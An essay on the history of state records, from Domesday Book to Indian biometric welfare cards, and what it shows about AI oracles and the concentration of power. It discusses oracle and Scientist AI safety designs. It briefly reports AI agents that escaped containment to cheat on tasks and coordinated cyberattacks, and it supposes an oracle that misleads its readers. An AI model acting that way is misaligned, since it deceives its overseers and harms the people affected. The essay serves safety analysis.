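# What the history of state record-keeping shows about AI oracles and the concentration of power

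## What legibility means and what an AI oracle is

Governments keep records of who lives in which house, who owns which field, and who owes tax or military service. For most of history they had few such records. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott called the premodern state "partially blind" because its officials often did not know their subjects' wealth, landholdings, whereabouts or even identity. Scott's term for what such a state lacked is legibility. A population is legible to the extent that a state can identify, locate and compare people and property from its own records, without asking local people.

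An AI oracle is a highly capable AI system that affects the world only by answering questions. The idea is newer than legibility and still largely theoretical. The two are connected because records are no use to a ruler until somebody turns them into an answer, which used to take a great deal of clerical labour. In 1686 the Marquis de Vauban, a military engineer, proposed an annual census to Louis XIV, saying it would let the king review the state of the whole realm in an hour from his own office, though clerks would first have had to prepare the tables.

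### Surnames and measures

Until at least the fourteenth century, most Europeans had no hereditary surname. Villagers could identify each other by a given name and perhaps a trade or a father's name, but a tax collector from outside could not. Scott asks the reader to imagine a tax collector facing a male population in which nine out of ten men share the names John, William, Thomas, Robert, Richard and Henry. So clerks wrote down second names, and made them up when the taxpayer offered none. Many of the people on these rolls probably never knew what the clerk had called them. The names became permanent later, once claims to property went through official records and an eldest son had a reason to carry his father's name. Scott treats the spread of surnames as a rough measure of a state's reach. In the Florentine tax census of 1427, a third of households in Florence declared a second name,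 compared with a fifth in the smaller towns and a tenth in the countryside.

Measures were just as local. In eighteenth-century France a *pinte* held 0.93 litres in Paris, 1.99 in Seine-en-Montagne and 3.33 in Précy-sous-Thil. A minister who wanted to compare prices or harvests across districts had to work out each district's units or trust the local nobles and clergy to do it, and they had reasons to prefer the confusion. A lord whose tenants owed a number of bushels fixed by custom could raise his rents by a quarter by insisting on heaped bushels instead of level ones.

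This is why commoners wanted standard measures too. In the lists of grievances that the French drew up before the Revolution, the Third Estate consistently asked for equal measures, while the clergy and nobility kept silent. Petitioners from Brittany called for "one king, one law, one weight, and one measure". The revolutionary government and Napoleon then imposed the metric system, though people kept marking the old units on their new metre sticks for years. The commoners had asked the state to make them more legible because the existing confusion favoured others.

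Scott's book is best known for its accounts of planning disasters such as Soviet collectivization, but it treats legibility as a capacity that can serve good or bad ends. A society that officials cannot see is sheltered from both income tax and universal vaccination, and he writes that its opacity hinders any effective intervention, whether for "plunder or public welfare". His public-health example is the US Centers for Disease Control, whose network of sample hospitals enabled it to discover toxic shock syndrome, Legionnaires' disease and AIDS. Amsterdam's statistics office produced a map of the city's Jewish residents under Nazi occupation, and he says that the same capacity could in principle have been used to feed them. In his account, the great disasters also required an ideology of over-confident planning, an authoritarian state willing to force the plan through, and a civil society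 too weak to resist.

Scott draws his examples from several continents and many centuries. David Laitin, a political scientist at Stanford, objected in a 1999 review that an author with that much history to choose from can always find confirming cases. This is a serious problem for Scott's general theory of why grand schemes fail, but less so for the concept of legibility, which requires only that some populations are easier than others to administer from written records.

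### Five steps from information to power

Turning a fact about a person into power over that person takes five steps, and a Spanish colonial scheme in the Philippines included all of them. In 1849 the governor, Narciso Clavería, ordered Filipinos to take permanent Spanish surnames.

1. *Collecting.* Each town received some pages from an alphabetical catalogue of surnames, and local officials assigned the names and listed who bore them. Whole towns ended up with surnames that began with the same letter.
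2. *Storing.* Clavería wanted every local official to keep a table of eight columns, among them age, occupation, tribute owed and labour owed, with a ninth column for changes.
3. *Reading.* Somebody then had to get from the tables to an answer, such as which taxpayers had moved away without permission. The labour or money that this takes is the reading cost.
4. *Deciding.* An official settled what to do with the answer: whom to tax, whom to exempt, whom to pursue.
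5. *Enforcing.* Priests, soldiers and civil officials had orders to reject any application or deed that did not use the official surname. The people and means available for this kind of work make up a state's enforcement capacity.

Clavería estimated that the list might cost as much as 20,000 pesos to make and would bring in 100,000 or 200,000 a year. The scheme fell well short, mostly because of problems with the local returns. Some officials sent in incomplete returns and others sent none. Those who complied rarely recorded people's previous names, so the government could no longer trace property and tax payments back past the change. An attempted census in 1872 was a fiasco. The surnames had taken hold by the twentieth century, which Scott attributes to the state's growing role in people's lives.

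Political scientists use the term information capacity for a state's ability to collect, store and use reliable information about its population and territory. That covers roughly the first three steps. Deciding and enforcing require other things, such as a ruler with a purpose and people who will carry out orders. Scott writes that in dictatorships, false records can become true because police and soldiers act on them.

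Each step depends on the one before it, so the scarce step limits what a ruler can do. A ruler with full archives and nobody to read them gains little from another million files, but may gain a great deal from a better index. Without police to act on the records, neither more files nor a better index helps much. In each historical case that follows, it matters which step was scarce and whether anything made it less so.

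### Who gains over whom

It matters also who the parties are, because the same set of records can shift power between several pairs of them at once.

States usually recorded their subjects' names in order to tax, conscript or police them, and people understood this. Historians attribute the English rising of 1381 to a decade of unprecedented registrations and assessments for poll taxes. But registration could also benefit people who couldn't escape a tax, because accurate identification helped them avoid paying it twice.

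A ruler also depends on intermediaries, such as lords, clerks, priests or informants, for local knowledge. The French lord with his heaped bushels was one of these. The economist J. Bradford DeLong, replying to Scott in Cato Unbound (2010), gave a much older example from the reign of the emperor Justinian in the sixth century. Justinian worried that great landlords were turning his soldiers into private retainers. Yet the head of his bureaucracy was Flavius Apion, whose own retainers beat up tenants who displeased him. The emperor could hardly learn about the countryside except through the man he needed to watch. DeLong argues against romanticizing illegibility because the tenants, who were hidden from the emperor but fully exposed to Apion, do not seem to have found it liberating.

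A ruler with his own records can bypass local intermediaries, and Europe's move from indirect to direct rule consisted largely of doing so. But direct rule seldom eliminates intermediaries altogether. When the French state required legal documents in French, provincials who spoke Breton or Occitan suddenly needed lawyers, notaries and schoolteachers to deal with the state for them. Scott notes more generally that making a society legible breaks up local monopolies of information but tends to give new advantages to those at the top who have access to the official records and know how to read them.

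The remaining balance is between parts of the state, such as a ministry and its rival, or a police force and a legislature. Scott mentions these rivalries only in passing, as one of the things that keep legibility projects from succeeding. They deserve more attention when the concern is power concentration, a shift of control to a small group that others can no longer check or remove, because the bodies that can check or remove a ruler are often parts of the state themselves. If only one office can consult the records, it gains power relative to the courts and the legislature, even if ordinary citizens notice no difference.

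These balances can shift in different directions. Uniform measures strengthened both the French state and the peasants against the nobility.

### Oracles and agents

The standard definition of an AI oracle, from *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), is an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. An agent, by contrast, pursues goals by taking actions. If a tax office asks which households have probably under-reported their income, an oracle returns a list, perhaps with a probability beside each name, and stops. An agent with access to the office's computers could go on to write to the households, freeze their accounts and check a month later whether they had paid. Of the five steps, the oracle does only the reading, and whoever asked the question still does the deciding and enforcing.

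The definition restricts the system's actions but not its goals. A very capable AI with its own goals could try to pursue them by misleading or persuading the people who read its answers. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. A stricter idea is a non-agentic system, which has no goals of its own and takes no actions beyond giving an answer.

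The best-known current proposal for such a system is Scientist AI, from a group around the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes its two components. A world model generates theories to explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. Both attach probabilities to what they produce. The group proposed using the system to help human scientists, to screen the actions of other AI systems for danger, and to help researchers build more capable AI safely.

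Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in Montreal in June 2025 to build it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a technical paper from LawZero and its collaborators, explains how the predictor is supposed to work, in three stages.

The first stage prepares the data. Most text is somebody's claim, so the system stores it as a claim, with its source and date, and treats the truth of the claim as a separate unknown. It would store a tax return as "this household declared this income". The predictor can then assign a probability to the statement "this household earned this income". This is meant to stop the system from absorbing the beliefs and motives of the people whose words it learns from.

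In the second stage, developers train the predictor. Given a statement $y$ and a context $x$, it outputs $Q(y \mid x)$, an estimate of the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of $y$ given $x$ after updating a starting set of beliefs on all the data. The developers may score the predictor only against a fixed dataset, never on what happens after somebody uses its answers. If a system were rewarded whenever its published election forecasts came true, training could favour forecasts that sway voters. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor trained without such feedback "disinterested" because its training doesn't reward it for bringing about any particular outcome. They argue that it can still predict how schemers and liars will behave without scheming or lying itself.

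The third stage controls whether an answer is released. Ordinary, inspectable code around the predictor uses it to estimate how likely harm would be if the answer went out, compared with saying nothing. If the risk is above a set threshold, the system withholds the answer.

The paper's main safety result is an inequality:

$$P(\text{training yields a dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

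Here $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any one level of training error, before training has favoured some predictors over others, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the factor by which training could raise that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ should be tiny because serious harm would take many wrong answers that fit together, and few of the possible predictors would err in such a coordinated way. They argue that $C_{\text{bad}}$ should be small because nothing in training rewards harmful effects. They prove the inequality under stated assumptions but rely on plausibility arguments for the smallness of the two numbers, so a sceptic should question those arguments. They also concede that a predictor might hold beliefs it cannot express in words, and they give requirements for the data-preparation stage but no algorithm that meets them.

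They also say that the result concerns only the predictor's own tendencies. It does not cover people who use an honest predictor in harmful ways, so the power an oracle gives its owner is a separate question. It also does not prevent anyone from building the predictor into a larger system that acts.

Scientist AI is still under development. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating Scientist AI's core components. According to Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and the system will first be used as a guardrail that blocks risky actions by other companies' AI systems.

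Those other systems are mostly agents. Bengio and colleagues noted in 2025 that the leading companies were focusing on AI that plans and acts across almost any task. By September 2026 Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, was discussing agents that had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and had coordinated to launch cyberattacks. Most frontier AI in use in late 2026 can act as well as answer, so a pure oracle is a limiting case that helps isolate what answers alone can do. But people also constantly use the same models to answer questions. An official who gives one of them ten thousand case files, asks which mention a certain address, and lets it do nothing else is using an agent as an oracle.

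## Domesday Book and land registers: taxing without relying on local lords

In 1086, clerks spent months establishing which estates each great landholder in England held and what they were worth. William I, the Norman duke who had conquered the country twenty years earlier, had ordered this survey of almost everything south of the River Tees, and Domesday Book was one of its results. No contemporary left a full description of the survey, so historians have to reconstruct it from the manuscripts. *How and why was Domesday made?* (Baxter, 2020) works mainly from the earliest manuscript, which is in Exeter and covers five south-western counties, and divides the process into five stages.

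### How the survey worked

William settled the plan with his council at Gloucester in midwinter 1085. It divided the kingdom into seven circuits, each with two sets of commissioners, one to make a first draft and the other to check it. According to a bishop writing at the time, the checkers were sent to shires where they were strangers, to find fault with the first group's work and report the guilty to the king.

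The commissioners had a standard list of questions for every manor, an estate run as a unit. They asked what it was called, who had held it in the time of King Edward, before the Conquest, and who held it now. They asked how many hides (the unit of tax assessment), ploughs, villagers, slaves, mills and fisheries it had, and how much had been added or taken away. They also asked what it had been worth in Edward's time and what it was worth now. The last question was whether it could yield more than it did.

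Much of the information came from barons, the lords who held land directly from the king. They brought details of their manors to the scribes, who combined these with existing lists for the geld, the national land tax. A baron who failed to account for an estate risked forfeiting it. The scribes arranged the resulting first draft by hundred, a district within a shire.

The second set of commissioners took the draft to public meetings of the shire courts. Juries, generally with equal numbers of Englishmen and Frenchmen, spoke under oath for the hundreds (divisions of a shire). Each village was supposed to send its priest, its reeve (the lord's local manager) and six villagers. Domesday Book records more than 5,000 villages and similar settlements, so tens of thousands of people may have taken part. They mostly testified about who held each manor and whether anyone had added to it or taken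 from it. When they disagreed, the scribes usually wrote down the testimony without resolving the dispute.

The scribes then recopied everything under the name of the baron who held it and added up the totals. Miles Crispin, for example, had fifteen manors in Wiltshire worth £59 10s. a year. About twenty scribes did this for the south-west, and Baxter, Crick and Lewis (2025) estimate in *Making Domesday* that the work took ten weeks in the summer of 1086. Finally, one main scribe condensed the returns for most of the country into a single volume, cutting the south-western entries by about 40 per cent.

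The University of Oxford (2021), announcing Baxter's findings, said the first draft of Domesday took under 100 days. But this estimate depends on assumptions about how many lines a scribe could write in a day, and Baxter says it proves only that the commissioners could have worked that fast.

### What the king could do with the answers

The second copying changed which questions officials could answer easily. With records sorted by place, they could see what a hundred owed, but to find one baron's lands they would have to search every hundred in every shire where he might hold any.

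The king had good reason to want a record of what each baron held. When a baron died, his lands returned to the king until an heir paid a fee to take them over. If the heir was a child, the king could keep the income for years, and he could also sell the right to marry a widow or an heiress. By 1130, payments of this kind made up about a third of royal income. With Domesday Book, treasury officials could list and value a dead baron's manors before bargaining over these payments, without first sending men to inspect the land.

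The first draft, sorted by place, was suited to collecting the geld, a land tax. Tax assessments were old and uneven, partly because earlier kings had lowered them for favourites. An official could compare a manor's assessment, measured in hides, with its yearly value to see who was paying too little. On the king's own estates, officials could also compare the number of ploughs the land could support with the number in use to find manors that could produce more.

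The survey also gave the king a list of disputed land, with 408 entries for Devon, Cornwall and Somerset. Some record encroachments on royal property or quarrels between landholders, but about 60 per cent concern land that somebody held without proper authority. The commissioners treated a baron's title as doubtful unless he could prove the king's express consent, even if nobody else claimed the land. By asking who held what, they also enforced William's new claim that all land in England was held from him.

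William had little time to use any of this before he died in September 1087. There is no clear evidence that anyone attempted the tax reassessment, and his successors dealt with only some of the disputes.

The book's reputation grew anyway. History Revealed's *What’s the background to the Domesday Book?* quotes in translation a passage from the late 1170s in which Richard FitzNeal, treasurer to Henry II, explained why the English called it Domesday. They were comparing it to the Day of Judgment, because when a dispute concerned something in the book, "its word cannot be denied or set aside with impunity". Its compilers had been less certain. In one Berkshire case the jurors declined to judge and left the matter to the king, and the main scribe left the separate list of south-western disputes out of the final volume. The book was final because people had to treat it as final, and they could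 come to treat an AI system's answers the same way.

Historians still disagree about what William wanted. J. H. Round argued in the 1890s that the survey was meant for reassessing the geld, and F. W. Maitland called Domesday Book itself "a tax book, a geld book". V. H. Galbraith objected that a book arranged by baron is unsuitable for a tax collected by place, and concluded that it was meant for managing the king's estates and his rights over the barons. David Roffe treats the survey and the book separately. He sees the survey as a response to a threatened invasion in 1085 and dates the book to after a rebellion in 1088. Robin Fleming sees Domesday as an attempt to restore order after a Norman land grab that accounted for over half of all transfers in some regions, though Baxter puts the contested share nearer a tenth.

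Baxter argues that the survey produced several records, each arranged for a different use. This would make Round right about the first draft and Galbraith right about the book. The Exeter manuscript supports Baxter. Its entries are listed under barons, but about 90 per cent of them still fall into groups by hundred, as one would expect if the scribes were copying from a draft sorted by place. Baxter concedes that there is no decisive evidence for the date of the final volume.

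### Checking the collector's word

A ruler who receives little tax from a district may not know whether the district is poor or the collector has kept the money. A list of holdings helps him tell, as the geld accounts in the Exeter manuscript show. For each hundred, the number of hides minus the exempt ones had to equal the number on which tax had been paid plus the number on which it was still owed.

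Suppose a hundred has 100 hides, of which 30 are exempt. At the 1086 rate of six shillings a hide, the treasury should receive 70 × 6 = 420 shillings. If the collectors bring 360, the tax on ten hides is missing, and they have to say which ones. The treasury did pursue such gaps. When the men who carried Somerset's money to Winchester could not account for 51 shillings and 3 pence, they had to pledge to repay it.

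This check works only if someone other than the collector supplies the list. William's second set of commissioners and the sworn juries gave him information that no single lord or official controlled. He still needed the barons, who supplied the details of their own manors and served as commissioners. Baxter thinks they cooperated because the survey gave them in return a publicly witnessed record of their land, which many had held for less than twenty years. The geld fell mainly on people below them, since the land that barons farmed directly was exempt.

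Later states went further and measured the land themselves. A cadastre is an official register of land parcels that records the location, size and value of each, usually with a map. If state surveyors have valued every field, the ruler does not have to take a local lord's word for what his district can pay. The lords understood this too, and Degrave (2024) recounts in *The Limits of Informational Capacity* how privileged elites in France before the Revolution opposed attempts to create a general cadastre.

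The French revolutionaries introduced a land tax in 1791 that was supposed to be proportional to income, but they had no reliable register of what land was worth. According to an official report of 1817, the average rate was 16.6 per cent in the department of Cantal and 10 per cent in neighbouring Haute-Loire, while individual taxpayers paid anything from 2.4 to 50 per cent. Napoleon had ordered a cadastre in 1807 to fix this. Surveyors were to map every plot, and state-appointed experts were to value it. They had covered a third of the country when his regime fell in 1814.

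Under the restored monarchy, communes whose taxes had risen because of the cadastre had the increases cancelled. A law of 1821 then made further surveying optional, left valuations to local landowners and ended efforts to equalize the tax between communes. Surveyors finished the map of France in the 1840s, but by then the landowners had removed most of the threat it posed to them.

But elites don't always resist registration. In *One-Eyed State*, Sánchez-Talanquer (2020) questions the usual assumption that they do, looking at places where land ownership is disputed. In twentieth-century Colombia, landed elites used the register to enforce their claims while keeping their tax bills low. William's barons had also wanted the record of title more than they feared the tax.

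### Records and state power across countries

Political scientists have tried to find out whether states with better records are generally more powerful. *The Lay of the Land* (Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues, 2020) presents an index of information capacity for 85 states from 1789 to the present. It uses five indicators: a regular and reliable census, a civil register of events such as births and deaths, a population register, a permanent statistical agency and regular statistical yearbooks. The index combines these using item response theory, a method from educational testing that infers a pupil's ability from which easy and hard questions the pupil gets right. Here, the method infers a state's information capacity from which of these institutions it has.

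Brambor and colleagues define state capacity as the strength of the causal link between a government's policies and the outcomes it intends. They treat information as one resource that strengthens this link. Their statistical analysis examines what makes information capacity grow, but doesn't test whether information strengthens the link. They find that information capacity rises with extensions of the vote but not with more political competition.

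Melissa Lee and Nan Zhang, in *Legibility and the Informational Foundations of State Capacity* (2017), used a different measure: how accurately people's ages appear in the census. People who don't know their exact age tend to give a round number, so a census with too many 40-year-olds and too few 41-year-olds suggests that the state has poor information about individuals. The Myers index measures this "age heaping". If $p_d$ is the percentage of people whose reported age ends in the digit $d$, then

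$$M = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{d=0}^{9} |p_d - 10|$$

Take 1,000 adults. With accurate reporting, about 100 ages should end in each digit. Suppose instead that 180 end in 0, 140 end in 5, and 85 end in each of the other eight digits. The deviations from 10 per cent are 8, 4 and eight times 1.5, which add up to 24, so the index is 12. At least 12 per cent of these people would have to change their final digit to make the distribution even. The index runs from 0 to 90, the score if every age ended in the same digit. (The full method first adjusts for the fact that deaths make 39-year-olds slightly rarer than 30-year-olds even when everyone reports accurately.)

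Lee and Zhang's data cover 370 censuses from 1960 to 2012, according to Knowt's *Lee, Zhang*, a set of study notes on the article. Lee and Zhang found that states with more accurate age data tend to do better at taxation and public services. But schooling also teaches people their ages, and economic historians use the same index of age accuracy to measure numeracy. A rich country with good schools could score well on both age accuracy and tax collection without one causing the other.

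In *State First, Then Democracy* (2017), Michelle D'Arcy and Marina Nistotskaya scored the quality, extent and age of each stable democracy's cadastre, or land register, up to the date when the country became democratic. They then compared the scores with the state's performance today. Countries with better early cadastres now tend to have more capable states and better public services. They argue that this is because a state able to monitor individuals before democracy could make everyone contribute to shared goods. Since the cadastres came first, it is less likely that today's good services produced them, but some older strength, such as a competent bureaucracy, could have produced both.

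All such comparisons have this problem, because a strong state finds it easier to take a good census, and reforms tend to arrive together. The Napoleonic cadastre, for instance, began in the same decade as a national civil code and regular censuses. Vom Hau, Peres-Cajías and Soifer (2023), in *No taxation without informational foundation*, add case histories of Argentina and Chile to their cross-national statistics and conclude that information capacity helps build the capacity to tax. But their cases show how much the cadastres depended on elites' cooperation.

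Comparisons within one country remove some of these difficulties, because national reforms reach every district. Degrave dated the cadastral survey in 2,697 French cantons, which are small groups of communes, and tested whether the state grew stronger as the survey progressed. Between 1807 and 1845, departments that surveyed more of their land did not pay more land tax, and if anything paid less. Tax collectors there also relied no less on coercion, which meant quartering soldiers with people who paid late.

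The results look a little better over the longer run. By 1881, communes surveyed under the centralized system before 1821 paid about 3.5 per cent more direct tax per head than nearby communes surveyed later under local control. Degrave adjusted for other differences between the two groups, such as distance from administrative capitals, but could not rule out every alternative explanation. In the published version, *The Limits of Information Capacity* (2026), Degrave argues that the effects of such a survey may remain local when political conditions are unstable.

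The evidence for a causal effect is stronger in colonial Mexico, where the Spanish Crown gained information without building a register. A new method of refining silver required mercury, on which the Crown had a monopoly, so officials could estimate a district's silver output from its mercury purchases. Francisco Garfias and Emily Sellars used this change to study how information affects central control. According to PoliSciData's summary, *How Silver Refining Centralized Power in Colonial Mexico*, they argue that a poorly informed ruler gives tax-collecting intermediaries autonomy to secure revenue, then takes it back once better information lets the ruler monitor and punish them. Degrave describes the effect they found as strong, but notes that they did not test a deliberate investment in records. The Crown could check its own mercury sales without anyone's permission, whereas the French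 cadastre needed decades of political support, and landowners weakened it before it was finished.

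## Parish registers and Indian welfare cards: records that gave people claims

In 1538 Thomas Cromwell, who ran church affairs for Henry VIII, set up a register of baptisms, marriages and burials in every parish of England and Wales. He wanted to reduce lawsuits over "age, lineal descent, title of inheritance" and legitimacy, and establish "whether any person is our subject or no". Knowing who was a subject served the Crown, but private people need to prove the other facts to each other. The historian Simon Szreter, in *The right of registration*, argues that the registers gave ordinary people legal standing that the poor in many countries still lack.

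### Proving who you are in an English parish

An heir who had to show that he was a dead man's eldest legitimate son could point to the entries in the parish registers for his parents' marriage and his own baptism, even if he couldn't read them. Parishes kept these registers even though, in 1540, no more than 20 per cent of English men and under 10 per cent of women were literate.

Registers of people also made registers of property more useful. The economist Hernando de Soto has argued that poor people in countries such as Peru cannot borrow against their homes and land because they lack legal title to them. Szreter replies that a title also requires an owner whose identity the law recognizes, which de Soto takes for granted.

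The registers mattered to people without property because of the Poor Law. Statutes of 1598 and 1601 required every parish to support its own poor out of a local property tax, and by about the 1660s parishes throughout the country were doing so. Taxpayers in one parish did not want to support migrants from another, so from 1662 the Settlement Laws set out which parish was responsible for whom, based on where a person was born, lived and worked. When parishes disagreed about a pauper, a local magistrate could decide, and sometimes the register entry was enough to settle the matter.

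An entry could also count against a pauper by showing that the parish where he was living didn't owe him relief, but then another parish did. Szreter thinks that without reliable rules about who could claim, taxpayers would have stopped consenting to the system, and that the registers were probably crucial to those rules.

He goes further and credits the combination of registers, magistrates and poor relief with helping England to industrialize. He argues that workers could leave home for a job because they didn't depend on a plot of land or nearby relatives for support in old age. England did have the fastest urban growth in Europe and stopped having famine deaths in the seventeenth century, well before its neighbours. But England is a single case and was unusual in many other ways, so it is hard to tell how much the registers contributed. It takes much less evidence to show that they helped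 people establish what they were owed.

Keeping the registers in the parishes also helped. Someone who knew where he had been baptized could easily find his entry, but a minister in London who wanted a list of all the young men in England would have had to send clerks to thousands of churches.

### Two kinds of registration in South Africa

South Africa had the beginnings of a similar system but abandoned it. *Biometric State* (Breckenridge, 2014) recounts that the colony of Natal required Africans to register births and deaths from 1902. The head of a household had three days to inform an Official Witness, a local man who also witnessed customary marriages. The witness reported to the magistrate and earned a shilling for each event, then most of a day's wage.

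Harry Lugg, a magistrate with twenty-one years' experience of the system, said that it worked well and that Africans saw registration as "conferring added status to a child". But in 1907 a chief named Sibewu told a government commission that people wondered what the authorities wanted with the children's names, and feared that the government would later "get hold of them, and send them off to some other place".

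Natal's police chief, W. J. Clarke, favoured a rival system, which was to fingerprint everybody. In 1913 he reported two cases of fraud by Official Witnesses, one involving 60 or 70 invented entries. In 1922, officials looking for savings noticed the £2,000 paid to the witnesses. The head of native administration in Natal cited Clarke's report, the payments stopped, and registration collapsed at once. A 1923 law made registration compulsory for Africans, but only in towns.

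When malaria spread through Natal in the early 1930s, the health officer George Park Ross complained that, according to the returns, it had killed a tenth of the population, and that nobody was registering the deaths. The government did register the births and deaths of cattle in the same areas. In 1942 doctors in the Transkei, another rural African territory, asked for registration so they could argue for a public health service. An official answered that the health service would have to come first, because without doctors the recorded causes of death would be inaccurate.

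Breckenridge blames this on the lack of a political constituency. Rural Africans had no meaningful representation, and customary law kept most of their property out of written records, so neither the poor nor the elite pressed for registration. Cost doesn't explain it, since a plan from the late 1940s would have added £5,000 a year to the budget when the state was spending about a million pounds a year on pensions for Africans.

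The government was much keener on records that helped it control people. By the 1930s it had a central tax register that was meant to include every African man over eighteen. In 1952 the apartheid government passed a law to register all African adults and record their fingerprints and their official permission to live and work in towns. Africans in the towns who could not show a pass could be arrested.

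By the time South Africa became a democracy, the state had fingerprinted its entire adult population. With democracy, the government's obligations to the people on the register changed more than the technology did. The new government used the register to pay pensions and child-support grants quickly to very large numbers of people. Breckenridge finds this paradoxical, because officials had built the register as an alternative to the local registration that might have served rural Africans much earlier.

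### Smartcards in Andhra Pradesh

The best evidence that identification can give poor people more power against officials comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. India guarantees every rural household 100 days of paid work a year. In each village, an official called a Field Assistant recorded who had worked, and often held the workers' post-office passbooks and collected their wages for them.

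This made stealing easy. Suppose a worker has earned 100 rupees. The Field Assistant reports 150, hands over 90 and keeps 60. Economists call the missing money leakage, and here it is 40 per cent of what the government paid out. The Field Assistant could also claim wages for people who had done no work and did not know their names were being used.

The state government introduced smartcards that stored each person's fingerprints and bank details. To collect wages, the worker inserted the card into a reader, scanned a randomly chosen finger and took a printed receipt. Banks' contractors hired local women, preferably ones unrelated to village officials, to hand over the cash, which government officials had done before.

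For *Building State Capacity* (2016), Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar worked with the government to randomize the order in which 296 subdistricts received the system. They assigned 112 to go first and 45 to go last, with 139 in between to leave time for a survey before the last group started. They then compared the first and last groups, which they say covered some 19 million people, by interviewing about 8,100 households in 2012.

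After two years, only about half the payments in the first group involved a card. The researchers still compared the entire first group with the entire last group. Comparing cardholders with everyone else would have been misleading, because people who worked more were probably more likely to get cards. The results therefore show the effects of a half-finished programme.

| Outcome | Without smartcards | Change where smartcards came first |
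|---|---|---|
| Time to collect a wage payment | 112 minutes | 22 minutes less |
| Wait between work and payment | 34 days | 6 to 10 days less |
| Household's weekly earnings from the scheme | 146 rupees | 35 rupees more |
| Households that did any work for the scheme | 42% | 7 points more |
| Estimated leakage of wages | 31% | 13 points less |
| Leakage of pensions | about 6% | 3 points less |

The leakage figure for wages is the least certain. Official payments were listed by job card, and households had 1.9 job cards on average, so the researchers had to scale up the official figures, which made the estimate less precise. If the welfare cards had made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in nine. But workers also reported receiving more money while government spending hardly changed, and that finding does not depend on the scaling.

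Most of the gain went to people who had previously received nothing while officials claimed wages in their names. A Field Assistant could no longer claim these wages without the person's fingerprint, and budget caps probably stopped him from making up the loss with more false claims. He seems to have responded by giving these people actual work.

Muralidharan and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of the fingerprints from that of the new paymasters. Payments became faster for everyone in villages that switched, with or without a card, which suggests that local payment was responsible. Leakage fell only among cardholders. This comparison is weaker than the main one because the researchers did not randomize who got a card within a village.

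William I's treasury checked its tax collectors against an independent list of landholdings. In Andhra Pradesh, the worker's fingerprint was the independent check, and the worker also got a receipt. Both the state government and the workers gained power over the local official between them.

Those officials resisted the change. Some tried to influence the choice of paymasters, and they passed complaints about the cards to their superiors much more readily than praise. The government nearly scrapped the system in 2013 but kept it, partly because the researchers could show that 90 per cent of workers who had used or enrolled for the cards preferred them to the old system. The estimated fall in wage leakage was also worth $38.5 million a year, over nine times the system's cost.

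### Stricter checks in Jharkhand

People in Andhra Pradesh who had no card, or whose fingerprints did not match, could still get paid. This left room for fraud. About 11 per cent of the sampled households on the work scheme's lists did not exist or had moved away for good, and the cards made no clear difference to that share. The researchers at first considered paying people without a card or a fingerprint match a loophole, but later suspected it was why the reform had not cut off people with a genuine claim.

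Their later work in the state of Jharkhand supports that suspicion. In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) studied stricter biometric requirements in India's largest social protection programme, which provides subsidized food. They combined a large randomized experiment with natural experiments, which are comparisons based on policy changes the researchers did not assign. Corruption fell, but between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms.

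Any identity check can mistakenly let through someone who has no right to the benefit, which loses the government money, or turn away someone who is entitled to it, which leaves a poor household without food. Officials who answer only for the budget will tend to make the check too strict.

### When a record helps the person in it

English paupers and Indian labourers benefited from records because the law already entitled them to something. Registering a birth in rural Natal brought few comparable rights, which may be why so few people outside the government fought to keep the system. Better identification does little for people who have no legal claim on the state, and it may only make them easier to tax or arrest.

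The person also had to be able to use the record against whoever was refusing to pay. In England, they could go to a magistrate, who was not part of the parish administration. In Andhra Pradesh, they had a receipt, and the paymaster did not work for the Field Assistant. Under apartheid, by contrast, the official file on an African worker had no space for the worker, or even the employer, to write anything.

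Finally, people needed a way to get their benefits when the system made a mistake. Andhra Pradesh had a paper list for people whose cards failed, while Jharkhand's stricter rules caused many people to lose their benefits. An AI oracle that judged eligibility for benefits would make mistakes too, and it would matter a great deal whether claimants could see and challenge its answers.

Sometimes other people can use a record on behalf of those in it. In the foreword to Breckenridge and Szreter's *Registration and Recognition* (2012), the historian C. A. Bayly notes that British Caribbean slave registers, created to stop illegal slave trading, helped abolitionists argue against slavery itself. The enslaved had little chance of using the registers in their own defence, but outsiders could read and use them. Like Scott, Bayly thinks that whether such records help or harm people depends on the politics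 around them.

### Registered for one government, used by another

The politics can change while the register remains. Sibewu's fear about the children of Natal was reasonable, since a later government did use registration to decide where Africans could live. German occupiers used the Dutch population register to find Jews. Szreter acknowledges both dangers but says they don't justify doing without registers, just as the Nazis' use of trains doesn't justify doing without railways. The comparison understates the danger of registers, because persecutors can use a list of names and addresses to identify and find their victims, which they can't do with a railway.

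Szreter's better argument is that being unrecorded also harms people. People without proof of identity have trouble inheriting, owning property or claiming benefits, and a health service cannot respond properly to deaths it doesn't know about. In 2007 he wrote that many states in Africa, Asia and Latin America, with half or more of the world's population, had no effective universal system for registering births or deaths. UN human rights bodies had not pressed these states to create one, on the grounds that poor countries could not afford it, to which Szreter replies that England set up such a system in 1538.

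People missing from the birth register can still end up in other state records. Rural Africans in South Africa went largely without birth registration for decades, yet the state still issued them passes and kept their fingerprints on file. This put them under surveillance without giving them a legal identity. Many poor countries have since adopted biometric systems too. Muralidharan and colleagues cite a 2013 count of at least 230 programmes in more than 80 countries, and India alone had issued over 850 million biometric identity numbers by June 2015.

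Szreter would protect people by treating their registry entries as their private property. They could use the information themselves, but governments and companies could use it only for public-health research. He also suggests making the registry independent of elected governments and answerable only to the UN and international law.

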